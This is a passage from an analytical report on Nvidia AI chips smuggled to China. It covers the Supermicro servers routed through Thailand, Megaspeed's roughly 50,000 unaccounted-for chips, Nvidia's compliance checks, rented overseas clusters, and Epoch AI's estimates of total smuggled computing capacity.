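The trade grew much larger during the H20 ban of 2025, when Chinese companies lost their main legal source of Nvidia chips. The Financial Times found over $1 billion in sales from April to July. Epoch AI estimates that this amounted to about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100e, assuming that 55% were B200s. One reseller, Gate of the Era, accounted for almost $400 million. With the same mix of chips, it would have handled nearly 10,000 in about three months, several times as many as Hao Global delivered in eight months.

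Gate of the Era sold many servers made by Supermicro. Some of them may be the same machines that American prosecutors describe in the much larger case involving Supermicro employees, so adding the two totals could count those chips twice. Demand for smuggled chips seems to have fallen when Washington lifted the ban in July, but Beijing then restricted imports of the H20, so it is unclear how far the market shrank.

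### Who buys these lots, and what they can run

The known or alleged buyers include universities, the appliance maker, logistics companies acting for others and, according to prosecutors in the Earthmade case, the Chinese government. Lennart Heim, an independent AI policy analyst, told The Wire China that quantities like those in Operation Gatekeeper may go to research institutions or to military users who run simulations on smaller clusters. He thought such schemes were unlikely to supply enough chips for the clusters of 100,000 or even a million GPUs that frontier development needs. An Nvidia spokesperson disputed the suggestion of military use, saying China has "more than enough domestic chips" for all its military applications.

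A single server with eight H100s is useful for inference. Its 640 gigabytes of memory can hold a model with 500 billion parameters at one byte each, with some space left for users' requests. An order of 300 chips would fill 37 such servers, each of which could run a copy of the model. A university department could use one server to adapt an open model to its own data.

Training a large model from scratch would take these chips months or years. On the assumptions used for Grok 4 above, with 35% utilization, Hao Global's 1,776 chips could repeat GPT-4's training in about 13 months and Grok 4's in nearly 26 years. William's 2,400 chips would need about 10 months for GPT-4 if they performed like H100s. These estimates are optimistic because they assume that all the chips are in one cluster with a good network and keep working.

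Owners of smuggled chips have a harder time keeping them working. Nvidia says it provides no support or repairs for restricted products, so a buyer has to find an independent repair shop or keep spare parts. This is a minor problem for someone running separate copies of a model on ten servers, because they can take one server out of service and keep using the rest. But a failed chip can interrupt an entire training run, and failures become more frequent as the cluster grows.

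### Each case as a share of a frontier cluster

The table compares the cases with the 1,112,000 H100e at Colossus 2 and with the 186,000 H100s that could have trained Grok 4 in 90 days. The universities' 56 chips are each counted as equal to a B200, which probably overstates their computing power.

| Case | H100e | Share of Colossus 2 | Share of Grok 4 cluster | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University purchases | up to 140 | 0.01% | 0.08% | Procurement records |
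| Four defendants, A100s | 126 | 0.01% | 0.07% | Criminal charges |
| Taiwan, 74 servers | about 1,480 | 0.13% | 0.8% | Criminal charges; eight chips per server assumed |
| ALX Solutions | about 1,600 | 0.14% | 0.9% | Criminal charges |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | 0.16% | 1.0% | Guilty plea |
| "William" | 2,400 | 0.2% | 1.3% | Press report |
| "Mike" | 4,800 | 0.4% | 2.6% | Press report |
| Earthmade | perhaps 8,500 | 0.8% | 4.6% | Criminal charges; inferred from value |
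| All sales found by the Financial Times, April to July 2025 | about 44,000 | 4.0% | 24% | Press investigation; inferred from value |

Even if all 7,000 chips in the Hao Global case had arrived, they would have equaled 0.6% of Colossus 2. Only the Financial Times total in the table comes near the scale of a frontier training run. A company that bought all the chips in that total could have repeated Grok 4's training in a little over a year. But the total covers several months of sales by many dealers, and there is no evidence that the dealers shared a customer.

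## The Supermicro servers sold through a company in Thailand

The largest smuggling scheme that US prosecutors have charged involves about $2.5 billion of servers, more than fifteen times the value in the Hao Global case. The servers came from Super Micro Computer, or Supermicro, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips and has annual sales of around $40 billion. On March 19, 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed charges against three men connected with the company. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, board member and senior vice president. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in the Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside contractor whom prosecutors call a broker and "fixer".

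Sun has since pleaded guilty, Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang has not appeared in court. Supermicro is not a defendant and says it was a victim. In August it said that a review led by independent board members had found no evidence that any current senior manager knew of the scheme, according to Hindustan Times' *The Other Nvidia Romance With an Executive at a Company*, a republished Wall Street Journal article. That finding does not cover Liaw, who resigned from the board in March.

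### How the servers allegedly reached China

The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the alleged route. Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They told executives of a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers from Supermicro as if for its own use. Supermicro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and then delivered them to Company-1. Company-1 had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China.

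Supermicro's staff had to approve such large orders, so the defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly prepared false records naming Company-1 as the end user. They used encrypted messaging apps to decide how many servers to order and where in China to send them.

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors do not give a total value for the servers that went on to China. They expressly say only that at least $510 million worth arrived there, diverted between late April and mid-May 2025. *US suspects Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand, Bloomberg News reports*, a Reuters story on AsiaOne, says prosecutors allege that at least $2.5 billion worth of technology was moved, while the Wall Street Journal describes $2.5 billion in orders and at least $510 million in diverted servers. The Journal's wording is closer to what prosecutors allege.

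The trade seems to have grown quickly. Company-1 became one of Supermicro's largest customers in 2024 and brought in $99.7 million in the last quarter of the fiscal year, according to ServerNews' Russian-language article *Подрядчик Supermicro Тин-Вэй Сунь признался в контрабанде серверов с ИИ-чипами NVIDIA* (2026). In spring 2025, at the start of the H20 ban, servers worth five times that amount allegedly went to China in about three weeks.

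### The dummy servers

Supermicro's compliance team audited Company-1 in August 2025. By then, prosecutors say, the real servers had gone to China. The defendants allegedly filled the storage sites with thousands of "dummy" servers, nonworking replicas of the real ones. According to Fortune (2026), they organized a team in Southeast Asia to set up the replicas and arranged the team's meals.

Some of the same dummies were used again when the US Commerce Department sent an inspector. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing them in a rented warehouse, using a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers and attach them to the replicas. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* dates this to December 2025 and reports that, according to the indictment, Sun made false statements to the Commerce officer.

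This could only work because the servers were supposed to be in storage. An inspector who expected them to be running in a data center could have asked to see them work. But billions of dollars' worth of AI servers sitting in boxes should have seemed odd, because a cloud company earns nothing from unplugged chips, and they lose value as newer ones come out.

### From $2.5 billion to 141,000 H100e

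Epoch AI estimates that $2.5 billion would buy about 80,000 of these chips, equal to 141,000 H100e. That is about $31,000 per chip, including its share of the rest of the server. At eight chips per server, the chips would fill about 10,000 servers, which fits the "thousands" of dummies.

The conversion assumes that half the chips were B200s. A B200 counts as 2.5 H100e and an H100 or H200 as 1, so the average is 1.75 H100e per chip. The indictment covers all three models, but the proportions are not public. Epoch AI interprets the indictment as showing that B200 shipments began in April 2025, so the earlier shipments were presumably all H100s and H200s. (Another passage in its analysis dates the switch to 2026, apparently by mistake, because the charged purchases ended in 2025.) An even split is plausible if Company-1 bought a large share of the chips after April, as the volume that spring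 suggests.

The other major assumption is how many of the servers reached China. The 141,000 H100e figure covers everything Company-1 bought. When Epoch AI uses the case to estimate total smuggling, it assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth of servers reached China. It bases this range on the indictment's statement that "most of the servers" ordered at the defendants' direction went to China through a network of brokers.

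The next table shows the effect of each assumption, in H100e. It uses a price of $25,000 per Hopper chip, which Epoch AI's figures for two other cases imply. A B200 must then cost about $37,500 to produce Epoch AI's average.

| Value that reached China | No B200s | Half B200s | All B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| $510 million | 20,000 | 29,000 | 34,000 |
| $1.25 billion | 50,000 | 70,000 | 83,000 |
| $2.5 billion | 100,000 | 140,000 | 167,000 |

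The total depends more on the value of the servers that arrived than on the share of B200s. The range of possible values changes the total fivefold, while going from no B200s to all B200s raises it by only two-thirds, because B200s are more powerful but also more expensive, so the same money buys fewer of them. Prices are also uncertain. At the $35,000 per chip in the Earthmade order, $2.5 billion worth of H100 servers would contain 71,000 chips instead of 100,000.

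Assuming an even split of chips and Epoch AI's range for the value, the scheme delivered 70,000 to 140,000 H100e. That is 6% to 13% of Colossus 2, and 38% to 75% of the cluster that could have trained Grok 4 in 90 days. The $510 million worth of servers alone comes to 29,000 H100e, or under 3% of Colossus 2. Even that is more than the combined total for Hao Global, Earthmade, the Taiwan servers and the other individual cases in the previous section.

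### How long it took to stop

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | The conspiracy begins, according to the indictment |
| 2024 and 2025 | Company-1 buys about $2.5 billion worth of servers |
| Late April to mid-May 2025 | At least $510 million worth allegedly goes to China |
| August 2025 | Supermicro's audit; dummy servers |
| Not public | BIS puts a hold on shipments to Company-1 |
| December 2025 | Commerce Department inspection; dummy servers again |
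| March 19, 2026 | Prosecutors unseal the charges; agents arrest Liaw and Sun |
| October 8, 2026 | Sun pleads guilty |
| March 2027 | Liaw's trial, after a postponement |
| September 8, 2027 | Sun's sentencing |

Prosecutors have not published the date of the first shipment, but Company-1 was already a large customer in 2024, so the scheme probably ran for at least a year before the audit. The date of the BIS hold would show how much longer it continued, but Epoch AI mentions only a "long gap" between the hold and the indictment. The hold most likely came in 2025, since the purchases continued into that year.

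The charges came 29 months after the alleged conspiracy began and ten months after the $510 million worth of servers left for China. If a single buyer had put the 29,000 H100e from those weeks into one cluster in mid-May 2025 and run it at 35% utilization, by the day of the charges it could have done about half the computation used to train Grok 4, or about twelve times that used to train GPT-4. In practice, the buyer would have had somewhat less time, because installing thousands of servers takes weeks or months.

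Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including obstruction of justice, under an agreement with prosecutors. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* notes that nobody has disclosed whether he will cooperate. His plea makes the conspiracy much harder to dispute, but a plea to conspiracy does not establish how many servers reached China.

The court had scheduled Liaw's trial for November 2, 2026. Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, reports that it moved to March 2027 after Liaw's lawyer disclosed a grand jury subpoena to Supermicro that could matter to the defense. The new date comes from that article alone, which is available as a repost on an internet forum.

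### The missing data center

What first made officials suspicious is not publicly known. The clearest warning sign was that Company-1, according to the indictment, "did not have the capacity to store or use" the quantities of servers it was buying.

Prosecutors have not named Company-1. Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the matter, identified it in May 2026 as OBON, a Bangkok company linked to Thailand's national AI initiative. OBON's chief executive denied any involvement in smuggling, according to Head Topics' *Thai-based OBON Corp. Suspected of Smuggling Super Micro Servers to China*. OBON had a public reason to buy Supermicro servers, because it announced plans in May 2024 to deploy them for Siam AI Cloud, which later became an official Nvidia cloud partner.

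The servers would have needed about 100 megawatts of data center space, which OBON did not have, according to Bloomberg reporting summarized in Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*. All of Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centers in operation. The estimate is reasonable, since 80,000 chips would draw 112 megawatts before cooling at 1.4 kilowatts each, the figure used earlier for an H100 and its supporting equipment, and B200s use more power than H100s. A data center of that size would have been hard to overlook in a country with so little capacity, and US officials argue that Nvidia should have noticed that it did not exist.

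Nvidia rejects this. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that a startup's growth plan in a friendly country was "an opportunity for America, not a 'red flag' to be feared". They added that startups can use servers as collateral to raise money for more infrastructure, including data center space. Nvidia also argued that Huawei's progress means Chinese buyers do not need to smuggle Nvidia hardware. Engadget points out that nobody has accused Nvidia of abetting smuggling.

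Nvidia's argument is a reasonable defense of a first order. A new cloud company often has to secure scarce chips before its building is finished, and a rule against selling to such companies would exclude many honest ones. The argument is much weaker for a customer that keeps buying for a year or more, to a total of $2.5 billion, and still has no data center. Nvidia sold its chips to Supermicro, which dealt with Company-1, so Supermicro was in a better position to notice. Supermicro's staff did go to check, but the dummies were there to deceive them.

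Daniel Remler, who used to lead AI policy at the State Department, told Bloomberg that he never got a straight answer about how Southeast Asia could absorb so many chips without serving customers in China.

### Earthmade and other possible connections

Greg Lui was arrested in the Earthmade case on October 1, 2026, a week before Sun pleaded guilty. Press reports often mention the two cases together, but nothing in the public accounts shows that they involve the same network. Lui allegedly sent his servers through Malaysia and Singapore, and federal prosecutors in Los Angeles charged him. NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*, a syndicated Bloomberg story, treats the Supermicro case as a separate prosecution.

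The money also seems to have come from elsewhere. Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, reports that two shipping companies based in Malaysia paid Earthmade more than $176 million between January and October 2024. The cases could still be connected, because prosecutors have not named the manufacturer that supplied the servers in Earthmade's $7.6 million order, and separate rings can use the same brokers. On present evidence, though, it makes sense to count the cases separately and add their totals.

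Earthmade took even longer to expose. A grand jury indicted Lui on September 29, 2026, nearly two years after the last of those payments. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) quotes an FBI official's claim that Lui sold the technology to the Chinese government. $300 million would buy roughly 8,500 H100s, enough to repeat GPT-4's training in under three months if a single agency received them all.

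Prosecutors in Manhattan are also examining whether entities linked to Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, helped smuggle Supermicro servers, according to The Straits Times' *US probes if Alice Huang helped smuggle Super Micro products*. They have not charged her. Supermicro says Megaspeed was never its customer, and Epoch AI treats Megaspeed as a separate channel with different suppliers. Singapore is separately investigating possible false declarations about server purchases. Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer* reports that Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry complained in November that Supermicro had cooperated only to a limited extent, and that the company disputes this.

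### Who received the servers

The press has named only one alleged end user, Alibaba, which is one of China's largest cloud companies and the developer of the Qwen models. Bloomberg's sources described Alibaba as one of several final customers and did not say how much it received. Some later articles left out the other customers. Tom's Hardware, for instance, wrote that the servers "were then delivered to Alibaba", as if Alibaba had received them all.

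Alibaba told Reuters that it had no business ties with Supermicro, OBON or any of the brokers in the indictment, and that banned Nvidia chips had never been used in its data centers. The second statement does not cover computing capacity that Alibaba rents in other companies' data centers. But the allegation comes from anonymous sources, and prosecutors have not publicly named any buyer in China.

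The way the scheme worked suggests that the servers went to many buyers. Several brokers took part, presumably each with their own customers, and the defendants discussed more than one destination in China. Some of the servers may also have gone to dealers such as Gate of the Era, which would have split them among its own customers. Matching the 81,000 H100e at Huawei's Horinger site would have taken well over half of everything Company-1 ordered, and there is no public evidence that any one buyer received that much.

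## Megaspeed: imported chips that inspectors did not find

Megaspeed International is a cloud provider registered in Singapore. Unlike Company-1, which allegedly had nowhere to run its servers, it has working data centers in Malaysia and Indonesia, where customers such as Alibaba rent chips. But Megaspeed imported far more Nvidia chips than anyone has publicly shown to be in those data centers, and US authorities have been investigating since 2024 whether some of the chips went to China. Prosecutors have not charged the company, which denies wrongdoing.

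### A gaming subsidiary becomes a cloud company

Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International, an offshoot of a Chinese gaming company, and took its present name in March 2023, according to a CNN story in Scripps News' *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*. Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman, had acquired the company and was a director until that November. Her holding company then sold it to a shell company owned by Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean. Four days after the sale, Nvidia made Megaspeed an official cloud partner, according to Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), which draws on a Bloomberg investigation. Megaspeed ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash.

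The sale came in the month US rules began requiring a license to supply chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever they took delivery. US investigators are therefore asking who owns Megaspeed as well as where its chips are. If the company was really Chinese, its suppliers may have needed licenses even for chips that never left Malaysia. Nvidia says Megaspeed has no Chinese shareholders, but C4ADS found a network of ultimate owners who may have ties to China.

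NDTV's *Alice Huang's Ties With Gaming Tycoons And Crime Syndicates* summarizes a Financial Times investigation that traced the plan to several Chinese clients of Inspur, a server maker that the US government blacklisted in March 2023. The clients turned to executives at another gaming company, who planned to buy an offshore shell and present it as a "neocloud", a company that rents out AI chips. Server makers buying from Nvidia in large quantities had to show that their customers had three years of corporate records and no Chinese majority owner. A dormant subsidiary from 2015 would have met the records requirement immediately.

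### 136,000 chips in, 86,000 found

Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth $4.6 billion or more, from its launch in 2023 to November 2025, according to a Bloomberg investigation that used Malaysian and Indonesian customs records. Over half were Blackwells. These figures come from a secondhand summary of the investigation, MEXC's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*. The chips averaged about $34,000 each, close to the average in the Supermicro case. Reported inventories of Megaspeed's sites include about 86,000 chips, leaving about 50,000 unaccounted for.

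This number is less reliable than it looks, because it compares a customs total that kept growing with an inventory from one point in time. The published figures also don't quite agree. Nvidia staff who visited the data centers saw only a few thousand Blackwells, according to inventory details shared with US officials. But Megaspeed imported fewer than 68,000 chips of older types, so an inventory of 86,000 must include at least 18,000 Blackwells. The larger count presumably covers warehouses or later visits. If the lower Blackwell count was correct for the data centers, more than 60,000 Blackwells were elsewhere when Nvidia visited.

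The 50,000 missing chips would equal 50,000 H100e if they were all Hoppers and 125,000 H100e if they were all Blackwells, or 4% to 11% of Colossus 2. The total is probably nearer the top of that range, because inspectors found so few Blackwells. At 125,000 H100e, the missing chips would equal two-thirds of the cluster that could have trained Grok 4 in 90 days.

The timing of the imports is disputed too. The Financial Times attributes $4.6 billion of hardware imported between December 2024 and December 2025 to one Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix. The two counts probably cover mostly the same shipments, so adding them together would be a mistake.

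### Where the other 50,000 could be

The chips may have been in storage. Jensen Huang told senators that data centers often keep computers in boxes for weeks or months before setting them up. Megaspeed also had a reason to buy early, because the Diffusion Rule was due to require licenses for Southeast Asia from May 15, 2025. It completed most of its purchases in the six weeks before that date. An Nvidia official told Bloomberg that the company had inspected separate warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China.

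But the official would not say whether the stored chips matched the number missing. By then, most of the Blackwells had been in the region for more than six months, a long time to leave perhaps $1.7 billion of hardware idle. Nvidia's staff also didn't see everything, and Huang testified that they got the impression that Megaspeed "didn't want us to look at all the boxes", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Even a box that inspectors do see may not contain a working server, as the dummy servers in the Supermicro case showed.

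Some chips could have been in transit or newly landed. A batch of Blackwells arrived in November 2025, the last month of the customs count, and any inventory taken earlier would have missed it. The size of that batch is not public, but the batch can't account for the Blackwells that had arrived by June.

Another possibility is that Megaspeed moved chips to other sites in Southeast Asia or resold them there. Indonesian police who raided a Megaspeed subsidiary in 2026 found rows of server racks stripped of their GPUs, according to NDTV, which cites The Straits Times. The empty racks suggest that someone removed the GPUs, but do not show where they went. Malaysia's trade ministry is examining whether Speedmatrix re-exported any of its imports. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that after months of work the ministry had not established that any such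 shipment took place, and that Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said there was no evidence that the hardware had left Malaysia.

Some evidence suggests that chips went to China, but it is hard to connect to particular shipments. Unnamed sources told the Financial Times that many of Megaspeed's processors crossed several borders over a few weeks and then sold in China for several times their retail price. Bloomberg found a 2024 investor presentation in Mandarin that claimed the largest cluster of any Nvidia cloud partner in an unidentified "specific area". A Chinese company with the same branding claimed to have staff in Southeast Asia and advertised jobs near a Shanghai site for people to work on restricted Nvidia chips.

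In November 2026, Bloomberg reported that a Chinese company founded by Alice Huang had obtained smuggled Nvidia chips, and that a Shanghai data center with links to Megaspeed had used them. This is the closest public link between Megaspeed's circle and chips inside China. However, *Chinese Firm Founded by Alice Huang Acquired Smuggled Nvidia Chips* (Mohan, 2026) cites a person with knowledge of the matter who said that some of the servers had first been sold to a different Singapore company, Aperia Cloud Services. Those servers were probably not among Megaspeed's imports, so they don't reduce the 50,000.

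Serial numbers could show whether chips imported by Megaspeed ended up in China. Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, checked the serial numbers of Blackwell servers that reportedly turned up in Shanghai and found that it had shipped them to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. Astera's Russian-language report, *Gigabyte выяснила происхождение обнаруженных в Китае серверов Nvidia*, does not name the customer. Nobody has publicly matched a chip in China to one of Megaspeed's import records.

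On this evidence, storage and late deliveries probably explain some of the gap, and diversion could plausibly explain some of the rest. There isn't enough public evidence to estimate how many chips each accounts for. Counting all 50,000 chips as smuggled treats the worst case as established.

### Nvidia's checks and changing statements

In spring 2025, four Nvidia executives told Gregory Allen, then a researcher at a Washington think tank, that the company checked where customers were incorporated, who was backing them, whether they had Chinese owners and whether they had enough electricity for the chips. Allen told The New York Times that the executives "claimed to have a compliance regime that made smuggling impossible". The newspaper's investigation, republished in The Business Times as *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*, found that only about three dozen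 of Nvidia's 42,000 employees worked on trade compliance.

Most of these checks concern the buyer at the time of purchase, so they don't show what happens to the chips a year later. Large orders also trigger site visits, but these help only if someone acts on the result. In the Taiwan case, the supposed end user showed inspectors a data center without the racks, power or bandwidth for the 130 servers it had ordered. An Nvidia sales manager allegedly emailed headquarters that the inspection was complete, and Supermicro approved the sale, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*.

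Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no-sell" list in June 2025. Yet over roughly the next eight months, more than $800 million worth of equipment containing Nvidia chips went to the company, according to shipping records cited by The New York Times. At Megaspeed's average price, that would be about 24,000 chips. Some arrived before the end of November, so Bloomberg's count already includes them.

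The way Nvidia sells its chips may partly explain why its block did not stop the supply to Megaspeed. Megaspeed bought servers from computer makers, and Nvidia told the Financial Times that it refuses to approve such a sale if the computer maker identifies Megaspeed as the customer. A seller that named another company would not trigger the block. The New York Times reached the harsher conclusion that Nvidia at times flouted its own list.

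Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said publicly in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and argued that the machines were too big to smuggle, since a Blackwell system weighed nearly two metric tons. That is the weight of a full rack of 72 GPUs. An eight-chip server is much lighter, and one of the defendants in Taiwan asked for a driver with a forklift.

In mid-November 2025, five months after the internal block, Nvidia said its visits had confirmed that Megaspeed's GPUs were "where they are supposed to be". A month later it said it had identified "substantially" all of the products and would visit again. Even if only a small percentage of the 136,000 chips were unidentified, that could be thousands of chips. Nvidia did not mention in either statement, as reported, that it had stopped approving sales to Megaspeed.

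Before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, Huang no longer denied that any smuggling took place, but he said it happened among the customers of Nvidia's customers' customers. He said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips and was still investigating the company and its affiliates.

Jensen Huang's personal relationship with Alice Huang, who is not related to him, affects how much weight Nvidia's assurances deserve, but it is not evidence about where the chips went. WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that, by his account, the relationship lasted from late 2024 to late 2025 or early 2026, so it continued after the block. An internal schedule listed a meeting between them in July 2025, but it is unknown whether it took place. Huang says a separate team managed Nvidia's business with Megaspeed and that he gave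 her no sensitive information.

Nvidia has since promised to appoint a chief compliance officer and to require some AI data centers outside the US to run software that verifies the location and identity of their chips. If the software works, it could detect that a chip has moved between inspections. It reveals little about servers switched off in a warehouse, the part of Megaspeed's stock that Nvidia knew least about.

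### Investigations and the blacklist

A US Commerce Department official and Singaporean police questioned Alice Huang in June 2025, and the police took her passport. They could not find enough evidence to charge her and let her go, but barred her from returning to Singapore, according to The Korea Times. Megaspeed says she left the company that August. Singapore is investigating possible false declarations, but it has limited information about the goods because Megaspeed's chips never physically entered the country.

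Singapore has brought charges in the Aperia case. Prosecutors say two companies bought 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025. At eight chips per server, that would be about 7,300 chips. The authorities have not said that any of them are part of the Megaspeed investigation.

The US Justice and Commerce departments are conducting a criminal investigation of Megaspeed. On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department added the company, five affiliates and Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, to its Entity List. Suppliers now need a license to send these companies American technology, and the government is likely to refuse it, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*. The listing came two years after the investigation began and 17 months after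 Nvidia blocked Megaspeed.

The department can list a company without proving that it smuggled anything. When it listed Apex, it cited a "significant risk" that the company was or could become involved in smuggling, according to Hindustan Times' *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling links*. Alibaba calls the listing erroneous and says Apex never diverted restricted chips. Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to count its GPUs. A published count with serial numbers would be better evidence than anything now available, but Megaspeed has not disclosed how many chips it owns or which models.

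### Rental and diversion from the same warehouse

Megaspeed's connection with the Chinese company Alibaba began in 2022, when Nvidia introduced Alibaba to Alice Huang, according to The Information, a technology news site. Alibaba would rent computing power from Huang's business, which would use Nvidia hardware owned by the company that became Megaspeed. After the US government restricted direct sales, renting became Alibaba's main way to use chips it could not buy.

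Apex prepaid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion for computing capacity in Southeast Asia and received some of their assets as security, according to CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal*. CNA's source said such prepayments are common in the data center business. They would explain how Megaspeed, with $5.7 million in cash, could import billions of dollars' worth of servers without income from smuggling.

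Internal documents reviewed by Reuters list $13.3 billion in Megaspeed contracts from 2024 and 2025, according to HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Recorded 13.3 Billion Dollars in Nvidia AI Hardware Contracts*. The total includes equipment orders, customer deposits, data center agreements and loans, so it may count the same hardware several times and cannot be converted into a number of chips. The documents do not show hardware reaching China or identify who finally used the computing power.

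One entry is specific enough to convert into a chip count. Apex ordered 440 Blackwell systems for $1.52 billion, or about $3.5 million each. At that price, each system was almost certainly a rack of 72 GPUs, so the order would total about 32,000 chips, or 79,000 H100e. That is nearly the capacity of Huawei's Horinger site.

A rental business of this size is also good cover for diversion. The purchase orders and import documents for a server look the same whether it will stay in Johor or move on to Shanghai. Large contracts with Chinese customers give the provider a legitimate reason to buy in bulk. Inspectors who visit will find a busy data center, and only repeated full counts of serial numbers would reveal that some of the chips had left. Resale prices in China give the owner a strong incentive to sell them there. Diversion is therefore possible, but the same records would exist if Megaspeed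 had kept every chip for its tenants.

### How large a rented cluster can be

Chinese companies lease 65% of Johor's data center capacity, but this figure covers general data center space, so it doesn't show how many advanced chips they use. A more concrete example is ByteDance, which reportedly has access to about 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia. If they are all installed, they are equivalent to 90,000 H100s and could repeat Grok 4's training in a little over six months at 35% utilization.

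| Capacity | Chips | H100e | Share of Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed's imports to November 2025, assuming half were Blackwells | 136,000 | about 240,000 | 21% |
| Megaspeed chips unaccounted for | about 50,000 | 50,000 to 125,000 | 4% to 11% |
| ByteDance in Malaysia | 36,000 | about 90,000 | 8% |
| One Apex order, 440 systems | about 32,000 | about 79,000 | 7% |

The Apex order may be part of Megaspeed's imports, so adding the rows could count the same chips twice. Even so, a single rental contract can involve far more chips than most smuggling networks have handled.

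Rented clusters can reach this size because their owners can operate openly. They buy complete racks, with the fast connections built in, and can sign long contracts for electricity. Nvidia and the server makers will repair what breaks. A smuggler has to assemble mixed lots from many sellers and gets no support.

Distance matters little for training, because engineers can run the job from China once the data is where the chips are. In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data to build AI models on Nvidia chips there, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025). US officials believe at least one Chinese laboratory has used rented Nvidia chips in Thailand.

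But the tenant doesn't control the hardware. The landlord can end the contract, go bankrupt or lose its equipment in a police raid, and the landlord's government can demand permits or let inspectors in. Apex tried to protect its prepayments by taking a pledge over Speedmatrix's equipment, which gives it a claim on the machines. But since the blacklisting, neither company can easily get American replacements or spare parts.

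Suppliers can also cut a landlord off, as Nvidia tried to do with Megaspeed. The largest risk is a change in the rules. The Standard reported in December 2026 that the new US restrictions had largely cut Chinese laboratories off from newer and more powerful chips. That may be premature for existing contracts, because operators have until mid-February 2027 to obtain licenses. After that, a cluster of 36,000 Blackwells will be far above the threshold of roughly 750 H100s, and its Chinese tenant's access will depend on whether the US government grants a license.

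A smuggled chip, by contrast, keeps working in China whatever the US government decides, for as long as its owner can maintain it. A customer who trains a model on rented chips can also keep using it on Chinese hardware after the lease ends, if they copy its parameters to China before then.

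## How many smuggled chips have reached China in all

Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that 660,000 H100e of computing capacity had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. This excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Adding up the known cases would not give a reliable total, because some allegations may be false and other schemes have gone undetected. Epoch AI's estimate is the most detailed attempt to allow for both problems.

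The median is about 3% of the world's AI computing capacity at the time and about as much as xAI owned. It is 59% of Colossus 2's capacity as of mid-2026, and 3.5 times that of the cluster that could have trained Grok 4 in 90 days. The interval runs from 26% to 144% of Colossus 2's capacity. The high end would mean that smugglers had supplied most of China's AI computing capacity.

### Two counts of the same chips

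Epoch AI separately estimated how many chips were diverted from legitimate supply chains outside China and how many were then resold inside the country. Nearly every smuggled chip goes through both steps, so the two totals should roughly agree.

The diversion estimate starts from a list of public allegations from 2024 and 2025, which add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two entries make up 89% of the H100e total: the Supermicro servers ordered by Company-1 (141,000 H100e) and the chips missing from Megaspeed's sites (111,000 H100e, if 80% were B200s). The next two entries, with 10,000 and 5,600 chips, match the $390 million in sales at issue in a Singapore server-fraud case. The remaining entries, including Hao Global and the brokers William and Mike, add up to about 13,000 H100e.

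Epoch AI then reduces these figures. It assumes that about 80% of the reporting is accurate, with a range of 61% to 94%. It also allows that only half of Company-1's servers may have reached China, and anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips. Finally, it divides the result by the detection rate, the share of smuggled capacity that has come to public attention.

The resale estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, the model uses 38 to 150 dealers, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. The geometric means of these ranges are about 75 dealers and 1,565 chips per dealer, which gives a total of about 118,000 chips. Epoch AI thinks roughly 82% of smuggled chips pass through such dealers, while some buyers import their own through shell companies. Including these direct imports raises the estimate to about 144,000.

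This estimate is very loose, from fewer than 8,000 chips using the lowest value in each range to 1.8 million using the highest. The range for the number of dealers is wider for 2025, at 20 to 200, because journalists published fewer dealer counts that year. For the months of the H20 ban, the model also allows for dealers selling at a rate of up to 40,000 chips a year, to account for companies the size of Gate of the Era.

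### How the simulation works

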